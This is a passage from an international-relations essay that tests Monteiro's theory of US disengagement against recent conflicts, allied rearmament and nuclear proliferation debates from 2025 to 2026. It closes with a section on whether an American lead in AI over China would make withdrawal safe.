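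Afghanistan is the most recent example. The United States agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw its troops, but it planned to delegate security to the Afghan army and police, which had about 300,000 members on paper, and to keep paying them. These forces collapsed in the summer of 2021, and the planned delegation became abandonment. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, and the last American aircraft left on 30 August.

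No rival great power moved troops into Afghanistan, though Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban government in July 2025, and Chinese companies have pursued oil and mining contracts. Graefrath expects rivals to hold back militarily in such cases because local resistance can make even an abandoned place not worth controlling, and Afghanistan is one of the clearest examples.

Pakistan had wanted the Americans to leave Afghanistan but later attacked the Taliban there. It had welcomed the Taliban's return, according to The Indian Express' *‘Open war’: Why Pakistan attacked Taliban in Afghanistan and what’s next*, because it expected a friendly government that would quieten the border. Instead, attacks inside Pakistan rose sharply from 2022. Pakistan blamed many of them on the Pakistani Taliban, a separate militant group that it accuses the Afghan government of sheltering. Kabul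 denies that anyone uses its territory to attack other states.

Pakistan and Afghanistan fought in October 2025, and Turkey and Qatar then mediated talks that produced no lasting agreement, according to Mediafax's *Pakistan atacă Jalalabad, în Afganistan; un avion pakistanez doborât și pilotul capturat*. In February 2026 Pakistan bombed what it said were militant camps in Afghanistan. The Taliban attacked Pakistani border posts a few days later, and on 27 February Pakistan bombed Kabul and Kandahar, targeting Afghan government forces as well as militants. Pakistan's defence minister declared "open war".

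Saifi, Popalzai and Mogul (2026) report in *Pakistan’s defense minister says latest clashes with Taliban mean ‘open war’* that Pakistan claimed that day to have killed 274 Taliban fighters, while Afghanistan admitted to 13 dead and claimed to have killed 55 Pakistani soldiers. They could not verify either side's figures, so it is unclear whether the fighting killed enough people to count as a war in the datasets that researchers use.

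The fighting has continued in bursts. Pakistan bombed Afghanistan again in June, and the two governments disagreed over whether the dead were militants or mostly children (CBS News, *Pakistani airstrikes kill at least 13 in Afghanistan, Taliban says*). After three months of relative calm, strikes on 1 October killed nine people by the Taliban's count and 22 "terrorists" by Pakistan's (Reuters, *Pakistani airstrikes kill nine in Afghanistan, Taliban say*, 2026). In mid-November, *Pakistan Kills 24 Militants, Including Two Afghans, in Operations* (Rahmati, 2026) reported continuing battles with militants inside Pakistan.

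The American withdrawal in 2021 helped to permit this fighting in at least two ways. American forces in Afghanistan had hunted some of Pakistan's enemies, and a 2018 drone strike there killed the leader of the Pakistani Taliban. Pakistan would also have been very unlikely to bomb Kabul while thousands of American soldiers were based in and around it.

The causes, though, are closer to Miller's than to Monteiro's, since neither buck-passing nor miscalculated alliances played much part. British officials drew the border through Pashtun lands in 1893, and no Afghan government has fully accepted it. Pakistan's nuclear weapons and far stronger conventional army did not deter the Taliban from attacking its posts. The first serious fighting came four years after the withdrawal, so other causes may have contributed, including Pakistan's long support for the Afghan Taliban.

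Since leaving Afghanistan, the United States has mostly stayed out of the conflict there. It killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, with a drone strike in Kabul in 2022, and in 2026 the State Department said it supported Pakistan's right to defend itself. Leaving ended America's part in the war. Monteiro's theory implies that it would, if the United States also stopped trying to control who governed the country.

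The cases since 1990 can be compared by what the outside power still had in the region when the fighting began.

| Fighting | Outside power's troops | Its authority | Main local cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia and Eritrea, 1998 | None | Some influence on both sides | Border, trade and currency |
| Congo, 1998 | None | Little | Aftermath of the Rwandan genocide |
| Kargil, 1999 | None | Enough to help end the war | Kashmir |
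| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | A base in Armenia | Weakening | Land lost by 1994 |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2023 | About 2,000 peacekeepers | Almost none | The same claim |
| Pakistan and Afghanistan, 2025–26 | None | Almost none | Pakistani Taliban havens |

Graefrath's distinction explains the difference between the two Karabakh wars better than troop numbers do, since Russia had more soldiers in the enclave when it fell than when it survived. It is less useful for explaining when wars begin. Considerable American influence in Ethiopia and Eritrea did not prevent a war. Little outside authority remained in Afghanistan after 2021, but Iran and the Taliban, who have also clashed on their border, have not gone to war. Every case in the table had a local quarrel that someone thought worth fighting over. Authority seems to affect which quarrels turn violent and how they end, but the table cannot show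 how much because it includes no peaceful regions with weak authority.

### What Washington announced in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has called for a smaller American role abroad more than any other American government since the Second World War. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) accused earlier governments of wanting to dominate the whole world permanently, and announced a "predisposition to non-interventionism" and an end to "propping up the entire world order like Atlas". It told rich allies to take the main responsibility for their own regions, and NATO members to spend 5 percent of national output on defence.

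Other passages in the same strategy make broad commitments. The administration intends to stop any state from dominating the world and, in some cases, a region. It aims to keep enough military superiority to deter a war over Taiwan, and to build forces that can stop an attack anywhere along the first island chain, the line of islands off the East Asian coast that includes Japan and Taiwan. In the Middle East, it wants to keep the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea open and Israel secure. For the Americas, it announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century warning to European powers to stay out. The corollary would keep outside competitors from having military forces or important assets in the region.

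Under Monteiro's definitions, a unipole that tries to prevent regional domination is defending the distribution of power, so this strategy is not disengagement. Africa is the only region it comes close to leaving alone.

| Region | Stated aim | Monteiro's category | American conduct by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas | Push out rival powers and win over governments | Offensive dominance | Strikes on alleged drug traffickers; seizure of Venezuela's president |
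| East Asia | Deter China, with allies doing more | Defensive dominance | A smaller American role planned in South Korea |
| Europe | Allies lead their own defence | Reduced defensive dominance | About 12,000 fewer troops than in late 2024 |
| Middle East | Shift burdens but protect Israel and the sea routes | Defensive dominance | War with Iran from February 2026 |
| Africa | Trade and mediation, no long-term presence | Close to disengagement | Mediation in Congo; air strikes on Islamist groups |

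The Americas do not count for or against disengagement, since they are the dominant power's own region. But American conduct there since 2025 has gone beyond preserving the status quo. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In September Daniel DePetris of Defense Priorities wrote that Venezuela had "bent to U.S. will".

In January the Pentagon, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, published its *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026). In a memo at the front, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out four tasks: protecting the homeland and American interests in its hemisphere, deterring China "through strength, not confrontation", sharing more of the burden with allies, and rebuilding the arms industry. Allies should expect less American help, according to Deutsche Welle's *US defense plan focuses on homeland,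 limits help to allies* (2026).

American planners have long prepared to fight two wars at once. The new strategy still assumes this could happen, but its most important change is to leave the second war to allies, as CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* explains. Its planners also expect Iran and terrorism to keep requiring American attention, although a few weeks earlier the White House had described the Middle East as no longer a constant irritant.

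A commentary from the Stimson Center praised the Pentagon for admitting that the United States was overextended and could not manage several wars alone. A European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2026) reported a Stimson expert's concern that the plan ranked threats but still implied that the United States could handle them all, and that it set no consequences for allies who spend too little. Caitlin Talmadge, one of the two scholars who studied outside forces in the Gulf, argued in *Breaking down Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) that the White House document was not a coherent strategy.

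### Troops and strikes

The cuts in Europe have been small so far. The United States had about 78,000 military personnel there at the end of September 2026, down from about 90,000 two years earlier and just over 100,000 at the peak after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to El Cronista's *US troops are leaving Germany as Donald Trump meets Vladimir Putin*. The two-year fall is about 13 percent, compared with about two-thirds in the 1990s. Congress has set a floor of 76,000. To stay below it for more than 45 days, the Pentagon must consult NATO allies, send Congress formal assessments and then wait 60 days.

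The type of forces cut also matters. In May 2026 Hegseth cancelled the deployment of an armoured brigade of about 4,700 soldiers to Poland and neighbouring countries, and of a long-range missile battalion to Germany (Britzky 2026, *Trump is cutting the numbers of US troops in Europe. Here's how*). The RAND researchers found the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground units such as the armoured brigade. Some European officials worry more about the Pentagon moving Patriot air-defence missiles and ammunition from Germany to the Middle East.

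European governments had feared that as many as 25,000 US troops would leave Europe. By mid-November the likely figure was about 5,000, because Washington was pleased with higher NATO defence spending, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). Most would come from Germany, and NATO members nearest Russia might receive more troops. dpa-AFX's *Berichte* (2026) reported that the review was taking longer than planned and that it was unclear whether the figure included cuts announced in May.

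The Trump administration has used force more readily than its strategy suggests. It bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. About three months before that war began, the strategy had listed Israel and Iran among the pairs of countries Trump had brought to peace. In November the war was still on the agenda for Trump's meeting with the leaders of Russia and China.

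In 2011 Monteiro expected Iran to keep pursuing a nuclear capability and thought the United States would probably oppose this, by force if necessary. Iran is a hostile minor power by his definition, so the war with Iran fits his account of dominance.

### Whether this is the partial withdrawal he warned about

In Monteiro's theory, partial withdrawal brings both wars between lesser states and wars that the dominant power fights itself. Both kinds occurred in 2026, when Pakistan declared war on the Taliban the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. These wars do not confirm the theory, because they had separate causes and neither resulted from the troop cuts of 2025 and 2026. Pakistan's conflict with the Taliban goes back to the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which an earlier president completed, and the Iran war happened in a region where American forces had stayed.

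In Europe the order was reversed, and an American withdrawal followed an American war. Trump was angry that NATO allies had not joined the Iran war, and that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had said Iran was humiliating the United States. The Pentagon then announced that 5,000 troops would leave Germany, as WSB-TV's *US to withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany in next 6-12 months* reported, and internal Pentagon talking points linked the decision to Merz's remarks. Monteiro expected exhaustion to push a unipole towards withdrawal, but resentment of allies who refuse to help may do so faster.

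Withdrawing troops over a chancellor's remarks also leads to a less orderly retreat. The Republican chairmen of the armed services committees pointed out that Germany had raised its defence spending and let American forces use its bases and airspace for the war. If allies can lose troops for what a chancellor says, they cannot easily know what would keep the troops there. Monteiro's argument that partial withdrawal makes the unipole unpredictable fits this kind of withdrawal better than the planned reductions that advocates of restraint usually propose.

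The administration promised in its strategy to pursue peace deals even in places of little direct importance, because they require only presidential diplomacy and take little time and attention. This amounts to exercising authority without troops, and the results so far are mixed. The White House claimed to have settled eight conflicts in eight months, but two of them, between Egypt and Ethiopia and between Kosovo and Serbia, were not wars.

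American pressure helped to stop some fighting. When Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in July 2025, Trump threatened to hold up trade agreements with both, and they accepted a ceasefire within days. After India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025, Trump announced the ceasefire. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that the two countries had arranged it directly. These cases resemble the Kargil war, which Washington helped to end but had not prevented.

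Settlements have proved harder. Thailand and Cambodia resumed fighting in December 2025, days after the White House published its claim of peace. That same month, the presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed an agreement in Washington, and within a week rebels had captured another Congolese city. United Nations experts say Rwanda supports the rebels. Trade threats can make governments stop fighting, but have not yet made them give up their war aims. An outsider that enforces an agreement has to stay attentive after the signing, and a government trying to do less abroad is likely to stop doing so.

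The new policy may be riskiest in Korea, though no fighting has happened there. The Pentagon judges that South Korea can take "primary responsibility" for deterring the North with "critical but more limited" American support (quoted in Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy*, 2026). South Korea is far stronger than it was in 1949, and it still has a defence treaty. But in the worked example, a promise was most dangerous when the protected state and its rival read it differently. If the South takes "critical but more limited" to mean that American forces would certainly fight and the North takes it to mean that they might not, each could push harder in a crisis than it would with a firm American promise or none.

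## How allies rearm when a protector's promise weakens

A government that doubts its protector can build up its own forces, look for another protector or acquire nuclear weapons. Of these options, Monteiro wrote mainly about nuclear weapons. He expected disengagement to reduce the systemic pressure to acquire them, which comes from fear of the dominant power, and to increase the regional pressure, which comes from fear of neighbours. If American forces went home for good, Iran would have less reason to want a bomb. Japan and Saudi Arabia would have more, because they would face dangerous neighbours alone. He did not say which change would be larger.

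Even if disengagement lowers systemic pressure, it might not reduce the number of nuclear-armed states. Debs and Monteiro (2016) point out in *Nuclear Politics* that only Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since the Cold War ended. They credit American predominance, because allies mostly trust the United States to protect them and its enemies risk an attack on any nuclear programme they start. A disengaged United States would frighten Iran less, but it also would not have bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel might still have done so, since it destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

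### Why a state may want the bomb and not get it

Debs and Monteiro argue that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to acquire nuclear weapons. It is willing if the security it would gain is worth more than the cost of the programme. It has the opportunity if its rival would lose more by attacking the programme than by letting it succeed.

A protector affects both conditions by covering some of the threats its client faces, which makes the bomb less useful, and by increasing the rival's losses from attacking the client. Suppose a nuclear programme costs 20 and the rival would lose 40 if the programme succeeded. The other numbers in the table are also invented, but they follow the theory's logic.

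| State | Protector | Security gained from the bomb | Rival's cost of attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 50 | 30 | Wants the bomb, but the rival would attack first |
| Weak | Unreliable | 35 | 50 | Builds it |
| Weak | Reliable | 10 | 80 | Doesn't want it |
| Strong | None | 30 | 60 | Builds it |
| Strong | Unreliable | 25 | 75 | Builds it |
| Strong | Reliable | 5 | 100 | Doesn't want it |

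A weak ally is therefore most likely to get the bomb while its protector is wavering. Once the protector has gone, the ally wants the bomb more than ever but can no longer build it safely, because trying may provoke the attack it fears, as B's arming does in the oilfield example. A strong ally can build the bomb in either case, so complete withdrawal would be more likely to lead to a Japanese or German bomb than to a Taiwanese one.

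By Debs and Monteiro's count, every relatively weak state that acquired nuclear weapons had a nuclear-armed ally committed to retaliating for an attack on its programme. Pakistan built its bomb in the 1980s, when it had some American protection but doubted it would last. France and Israel also had American support, but it did not cover everything they wanted.

North Korea is harder to fit to the theory. Debs and Monteiro argue that it was able to build nuclear weapons because it could do great damage to South Korea with conventional weapons, which deterred an attack even though China was an unreliable ally. This is plausible, but it requires counting a very poor state as strong. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so judging one or two of them differently would weaken the pattern considerably.

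### South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s

South Korea had about 50,000 soldiers fighting alongside the Americans in Vietnam at one point, and its president, Park Chung-hee, thought this would keep American troops in Korea. In August 1969 President Nixon told Park that the United States would not reduce its commitments. Within months Nixon had decided to cut the force in Korea, and in 1970 Washington announced that one of the two American divisions there would leave by mid-1971. The withdrawal reduced the number of American troops from about 61,000 to 40,000. In August 1970 the vice president, Spiro Agnew, said that the remaining troops would be gone within five years.

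That same month Park's government set up two agencies to study whether to build nuclear weapons. A weapons programme began in 1972, and by 1974 South Korea had signed a contract with a French company to design a plant that would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. It also arranged to buy a suitable reactor from Canada.

North Korea had been threatening the South for years. In January 1968 its commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee in his official residence, and Park was furious when President Johnson refused to promise retaliation for another such raid. But he started a nuclear weapons programme only after the United States cut its troops in South Korea. The number of American nuclear weapons there stayed the same throughout, so the soldiers' departure seems to have worried him more than any change in nuclear protection. The evidence for this is indirect, mainly the timing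 and Park's protests to American officials.

India's 1974 nuclear test alarmed Washington. American officials pressed France and Canada not to supply South Korea with nuclear equipment, and told President Park that he was endangering his reactor loans and the alliance. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, and gave up the French plant early the next year. Suspicions returned after President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw all American ground combat troops from South Korea. Carter suspended the plan in 1979, but South Korean scientists were still doing secret plutonium research in the early 1980s.

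Taiwan began its nuclear weapons program after China's first nuclear test in 1964, so American withdrawal was not its original reason. It had a Canadian reactor running by 1973. By then Nixon had visited Beijing, and Taiwan could see that American support was shrinking. International inspectors and American intelligence found signs of work on plutonium, and in 1976 Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised not to extract any. The following year the United States made Taiwan dismantle its plutonium laboratory and shut down the reactor for a time.

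The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, withdrew its last troops that year and ended the defence treaty. Taiwan resumed its nuclear work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist in the programme who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, and Washington forced Taiwan to close the reactor for good.

Debs and Monteiro credit renewed American guarantees for South Korea's restraint and American pressure for Taiwan's. They think pressure worked on Taiwan because it was too weak to manage without the support it still had. But the United States both pressured and reassured South Korea within a few years, so it is difficult to say which mattered more there.

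The United States had not left Taiwan completely when it stopped Taiwan from building a bomb. It still sold Taiwan weapons and supplied fuel for its nuclear power stations. A unipole that disengaged as fully as Monteiro's theory requires would have had much less to threaten Taiwan with.

### Protection and the threat to end it

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that states with security guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, but not necessarily large.

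Gartzke and Kroenig, who introduced the journal issue containing the study, noted that it supported what officials already believed. Other research is less clear. Debs and Monteiro cite one study that found American troops had no effect on whether their hosts sought nuclear weapons, although histories of South Korea and Taiwan stress fears about troop withdrawals. Findings also differ on whether stationing American nuclear weapons in allied countries makes those countries less interested in building their own.

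Selection probably distorts these results, as it does the studies of American troops and war. The United States protects many states that would otherwise probably want the bomb, but it may refuse guarantees to governments it expects to build one anyway.

A guarantee can also restrain an ally because the protector can threaten to end it. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued this in a 2015 article on West Germany. He found that West German leaders repeatedly doubted American promises and wanted nuclear weapons of their own, and that American threats to withdraw military support made them give up the idea. Many scholars had assumed that West Germany was content to rely on American nuclear weapons.

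Gerzhoy argues that a threat to withdraw protection works only if the ally depends on its protector and believes that the protection will continue if it complies. An ally that expects to be abandoned whatever it does has little reason to comply, so a protector that plans to leave is less able to coerce its ally as well as less able to reassure it.

Debs and Monteiro add that a protector's threats work only on allies that are weak compared with their enemies. A strong ally could build the bomb alone, so its protector has to offer more protection or accept a nuclear-armed ally. South Korea was the weaker of the two Koreas in the 1970s, but its conventional forces are now far better equipped than the North's. The Pentagon's plan for "more limited" support there would reduce protection, the only thing Debs and Monteiro expect to restrain a strong ally.

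The Federation of American Scientists' *Don't Let American Allies Go Nuclear* estimates that perhaps 40 states could build nuclear weapons if they decided to, besides the nine that already have them, and credits American efforts with keeping the number of nuclear states so low. Dalton (2026) observes that officials used to worry mainly about enemies such as Iraq and Libya, but many of the most likely candidates are now American friends. He lists Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea among the friendly states with some public debate about acquiring nuclear weapons.

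### A test for telling partners from rivals

Advocates of offshore balancing expect abandoned allies to arm together against a common threat, while Monteiro expects neighbours to arm against each other. Total military spending rises in both cases, so it can't show which is happening.

How much neighbours rearm depends on how each responds to the other's forces. Suppose an outside threat would lead each of two neighbours to spend an extra 10 if the other did nothing. If they are partners, each can rely on the other and spend less. If each saves a quarter of whatever the other adds, both end up spending 8 more. If they are rivals who also fear each other, each might instead add a quarter of the other's increase, and both end up spending about 13 more. Spending rises in both cases, and nobody can observe what each would have spent alone.

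Government conduct is easier to observe than these responses. The table gives four signs that don't depend on knowing anyone's private intentions.

| What to look at | Arming together | Arming against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Where new forces go | Towards the common enemy, sometimes on a neighbour's territory | Towards the neighbour's border, coast or islands |
| What neighbours share | Bases, intelligence, weapons purchases | Little, or only through an outside power |
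| How neighbours react to an increase | They welcome it, or complain that it is too small | They protest or try to match it |
| What happens in a quarrel | Military cooperation continues | Military cooperation stops |

The test shows only whether former allies are turning on one another, not whether a region is peaceful. If Poland and Germany arm together against Russia, they pass the test but are still in a security competition with a neighbour, and Monteiro's theory allows for a war between them and Russia. Because American troops remain in Europe, Northeast Asia and the Gulf, the test so far shows how allies behave when they doubt their protector, and they may behave differently once it has left.

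### Europe

At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members promised to raise annual security spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. They agreed to spend 3.5 percent on their armed forces and related core needs, and 1.5 percent on things such as roads, bridges and protection against cyberattacks. Spain said it could meet its military obligations with about 2.1 percent.

NATO estimated in August 2025 that its European members and Canada would spend 2.27 percent of their combined GDP on defense that year, up from 2.02 percent in 2024 and 1.43 percent in 2014. If the share kept rising as fast as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would reach 3.5 percent around 2030, but governments often find the first increases easier than later ones.

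Fear of Russia explains much of the increase in military spending. Poland spent the largest share of GDP, about 4.5 percent, followed by Lithuania and Latvia, and all three border Russia or its ally Belarus. Doubts about the United States should affect Spain roughly as much as Poland, but Spain has done much less. American pressure and doubts about American protection probably also raised spending, especially in Germany, which changed its constitution in March 2025 to exempt most military spending from its debt limit.

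Most of Europe is rearming together. Germany is stationing a brigade of about 4,800 soldiers in Lithuania, at Lithuania's invitation. The European Union has created a €150 billion loan fund, mostly for weapons that countries buy jointly, and set aside the largest share for Poland. Although Germany invaded Poland in 1939, Polish ministers have complained for years that Germany does too little on defence. This is good evidence against the expectation that the great powers of western and central Europe would become rivals again, though NATO's American-led command still organises much of their cooperation.

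Greece and Turkey are the exception because their rivalry gives them reason to rearm even without a fear of Russia. Greece announced a 12-year rearmament plan worth about €25 billion in April 2025, and Turkey ordered 20 Typhoon fighters from Britain that October. Greece has also tried to keep Turkey out of the EU's defence loan scheme. Their rivalry began long before doubts about American protection, but President Clinton's telephone calls helped to defuse a crisis between them in 1996.

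France has offered to replace some of America's nuclear protection. President Emmanuel Macron proposed a debate on the subject in March 2025. In July, France and Britain declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. In March 2026 Macron said that France would build more warheads, involve European partners in its nuclear exercises and consider temporarily sending nuclear-capable aircraft to their territory. The French president would still decide alone whether to use the weapons.

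A French guarantee has the same weakness as an American one. Poles would have to believe that France would risk an attack on Paris to defend Warsaw, even after it elects a new president in April 2027. By the logic of Debs and Monteiro's theory, France could prove reliable enough to make a Polish bomb unnecessary, or unreliable enough to leave Poland wanting one.

Polish leaders have raised several nuclear options. Donald Tusk, the prime minister, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should consider opportunities related to nuclear weapons, and President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station some in the country. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, said in February 2026 that Poland should work towards its own nuclear capability within international rules.

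Poles can see what happened to Ukraine. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia gave it assurances but did not promise to defend it. According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, about 30 percent of Ukrainians wanted to keep the weapons in 1994, and by December 2024, 73 percent wanted nuclear weapons restored. Ukraine would find it very hard to build them while at war with Russia, which would have strong reasons to attack the programme. Ukraine's position is close to the first row of the table on weak and strong states.

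### Northeast Asia

Japan's government said in 2022 that it would raise security spending to 2 percent of national output by the 2027 financial year, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi brought the target forward by two years. Japan's 2026 defence budget was a record, at about 9 trillion yen. South Korea increased its defence budget by about 7.5 percent for 2026 and promised the United States that it would eventually spend 3.5 percent of output.

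South Koreans talk more openly about nuclear weapons than any other American ally. The Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, found in March 2025 that 76 percent of South Koreans supported building them. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* traces a change in the debate to 2023, when Yoon Suk-yeol, then president, spoke of his country's capacity to build nuclear weapons, an idea that conservative candidates had campaigned on for over a decade. That April he and President Biden signed the Washington Declaration, which gave South Korea a larger part in planning for American nuclear use and in which South Korea restated its promise not to build its own weapons. CSIS finds that this calmed the debate without ending it.

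President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has ruled out South Korean nuclear weapons. Support for them in polls is also a poor guide to policy, because respondents rarely have to weigh the sanctions and loss of reactor fuel that would probably follow.

*Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts, 2025) describes shared control of American nuclear weapons as a possible compromise for allies such as South Korea, which face greater threats and a less reliable protector but still have strong reasons not to build nuclear weapons themselves. The idea comes from NATO, some of whose members host American bombs for their own aircraft to carry.

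Japan has mostly kept open the option of building nuclear weapons without acting on it. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but waited until 1976 to ratify it, partly because some members of parliament pointed out that the United States could end the alliance with one year's notice. Before the vote, Japan's foreign minister went to Washington for a fresh promise of protection against nuclear attack. Japan also insisted on its right to extract plutonium for civilian use. It now owns about 44 tonnes, roughly 8.6 tonnes of it in Japan. International inspectors count 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for about 1,000.

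In December 2025, Japanese media reported that an official who advised Takaichi on security thought Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government said its policy had not changed.

Japan and South Korea both fear North Korea and, to different degrees, China. Since December 2023 they have shared live warnings of North Korean missiles, and in 2024 they began regular exercises with the United States. But both arrangements depend on the United States. Japan and South Korea are not allied with each other, neither would welcome the other's troops, and both claim a group of islets that South Korea controls. In November 2025 Japan refused to refuel South Korean display aircraft because one had flown near the islets, and South Korea cancelled a joint rescue exercise.

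Allies also show early signs of imitating one another. After President Trump agreed in October 2025 that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines, Japan's defence minister mentioned South Korea's plans in arguing that Japan should consider them too. He may have been using those plans to support the case for submarines that would be useful against China. But if South Korea built nuclear weapons, Japan would face much stronger pressure to follow, even though the weapons would be aimed at the North. America's allies in Northeast Asia are arming in parallel against some of the same enemies, and they rely on the United States to keep them working together.

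### The Gulf

On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Qatar's capital where Hamas leaders were meeting. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, and the United States did not stop the attack. Eight days later Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a defence pact that treats aggression against one as aggression against both. They had been discussing a pact since long before the attack, so the bombing can better explain when they signed than why they wanted one.

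Pakistan's defence minister first suggested that the pact with Saudi Arabia gave the kingdom access to Pakistan's nuclear capability, then said that nuclear weapons were not on the agenda. The two governments may find the ambiguity useful. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said since 2018 that if Iran got the bomb his country would follow, and a promise from a nuclear-armed friend is cheaper and less dangerous than a Saudi nuclear programme. But the promise is doubtful, because Pakistan keeps its nuclear weapons to deter India and has been fighting the Taliban on its other border.

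The pact suggests that a major power can also sell protection, which makes the Gulf less isolated than Monteiro's theory implies. The pact also ties the Gulf to South Asia's disputes.

Washington responded by promising more protection. In an order that became public on 1 October, Trump declared that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security, and in November he signed a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia. During the 2026 war Iran nevertheless fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Hosting those forces now exposes these states to some of the danger that American protection is supposed to prevent.

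The Gulf states have a common enemy in Iran and buy American air-defence systems that could work together, but they have a poor record of cooperating. From 2017 to 2021 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates led a blockade of Qatar, where American troops were stationed. In December 2025 Saudi aircraft bombed a shipment at a Yemeni port that Riyadh said contained weapons from the Emirates for Yemeni separatists. The Emirates denied this, but withdrew their remaining forces from Yemen.

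| Region | Common enemy | Evidence of arming together | Evidence of rivalry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Russia | German brigade in Lithuania; joint purchases | Greece and Turkey | Mostly together |
| Northeast Asia | North Korea and China | Shared missile warnings; joint exercises | Disputed islets; competing submarine plans | In parallel, through Washington |
| The Gulf | Iran | Compatible air defences; Saudi–Pakistani pact | Qatar blockade; Saudi strike in Yemen | Mixed, with open rivalry |

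The Gulf states quarrelled while the United States was there, so their quarrels are poor evidence that an American departure would cause such disputes. But the quarrels do make it harder to believe that these states would organise a common defence without the United States. Europeans have shared bases, commands and buying schemes that they could keep using if the Americans left. Japan and South Korea would have to negotiate most such arrangements with each other for the first time.

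## Whether a lead in AI would make withdrawal safe for the leader

A withdrawal can be safe in three senses. It is safe for the state that leaves if that state then avoids war, attack and foreign control. It is safe for the regions left behind if their states don't fight one another. It is safe for everyone if it doesn't cause harm that spreads worldwide, such as a nuclear war or a race to build AI that nobody can control. Monteiro's prediction that a disengaged unipole will be at peace concerns only the first sense.

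A country far ahead in AI might think it could withdraw without endangering itself, whatever happened to others. Writers on AI rivalry mostly discuss races and slowdowns, so applying their work to withdrawal takes some inference.

### What kind of advantage AI would give

Monteiro claimed that his theory would survive changes in military technology, with two exceptions. One is a weapon that spreads so widely that every state can deter every other. Some scholars think nuclear weapons could have this effect if enough states had them. All minor powers would then be major powers, and the sole great power might have so little use for its distant forces that "unipole" would no longer describe it. The other is the ability to carry out a disarming nuclear first strike, which would turn a unipole into a hegemon. A smaller advantage would not change his predictions.

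Some analysts think AI could give the leading state something close to a disarming strike. According to the Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND warned a Senate committee that artificial general intelligence, a theoretical AI system that outperforms people, might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" for whoever had it first. To meet Monteiro's condition, the weapon would have to disable the nuclear forces of at least eight other states, including missiles on submarines, and the leader would have to trust it without a full test. Monteiro cited research suggesting that the United States had a chance of carrying out such a strike against Russia alone. A state that acquired a weapon that met the condition could bring all its soldiers home and still dictate to other states.

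There is more evidence that AI spreads quickly. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 models that other developers had built from one Chinese family, Alibaba's Qwen. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

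AI may give many states the power to harass the leader but not to deter it, even if their software is similar to the leader's. Nuclear weapons deter a better-armed opponent because a few warheads that get through will destroy cities. But a hacking tool works only on flaws that the defender has not fixed, and a defender whose model is four months newer may have found them first. This conclusion about deterrence is an inference from how the weapons work, and a cheap way to make biological weapons could overturn it.

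On present evidence, an AI lead looks like an ordinary technological advantage, so Monteiro's prediction that a unipole will be at peace after withdrawing completely still applies to the leader. But it applies equally to a unipole without an AI lead.

### How large the lead is and how long it might last

Most estimates that measure the American lead over China in months put it between four and nine, while those based on percentage differences in test scores find almost no lead. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a similar finding by Bloomberg Intelligence from a single test, LiveBench. Epoch AI, the American government's AI testing centre CAISI (2026) and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* each combine many tests.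 Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, relayed figures on hacking ability from Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Source | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many tests combined, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | Five fields, including private tests, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Import AI | Narrow hacking skills, leading closed models against Chinese open ones, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
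| 80,000 Hours | Dozens of tests, late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Business Today | Best models' scores, March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| The Business Times | LiveBench scores, September 2026 | 3 percent |

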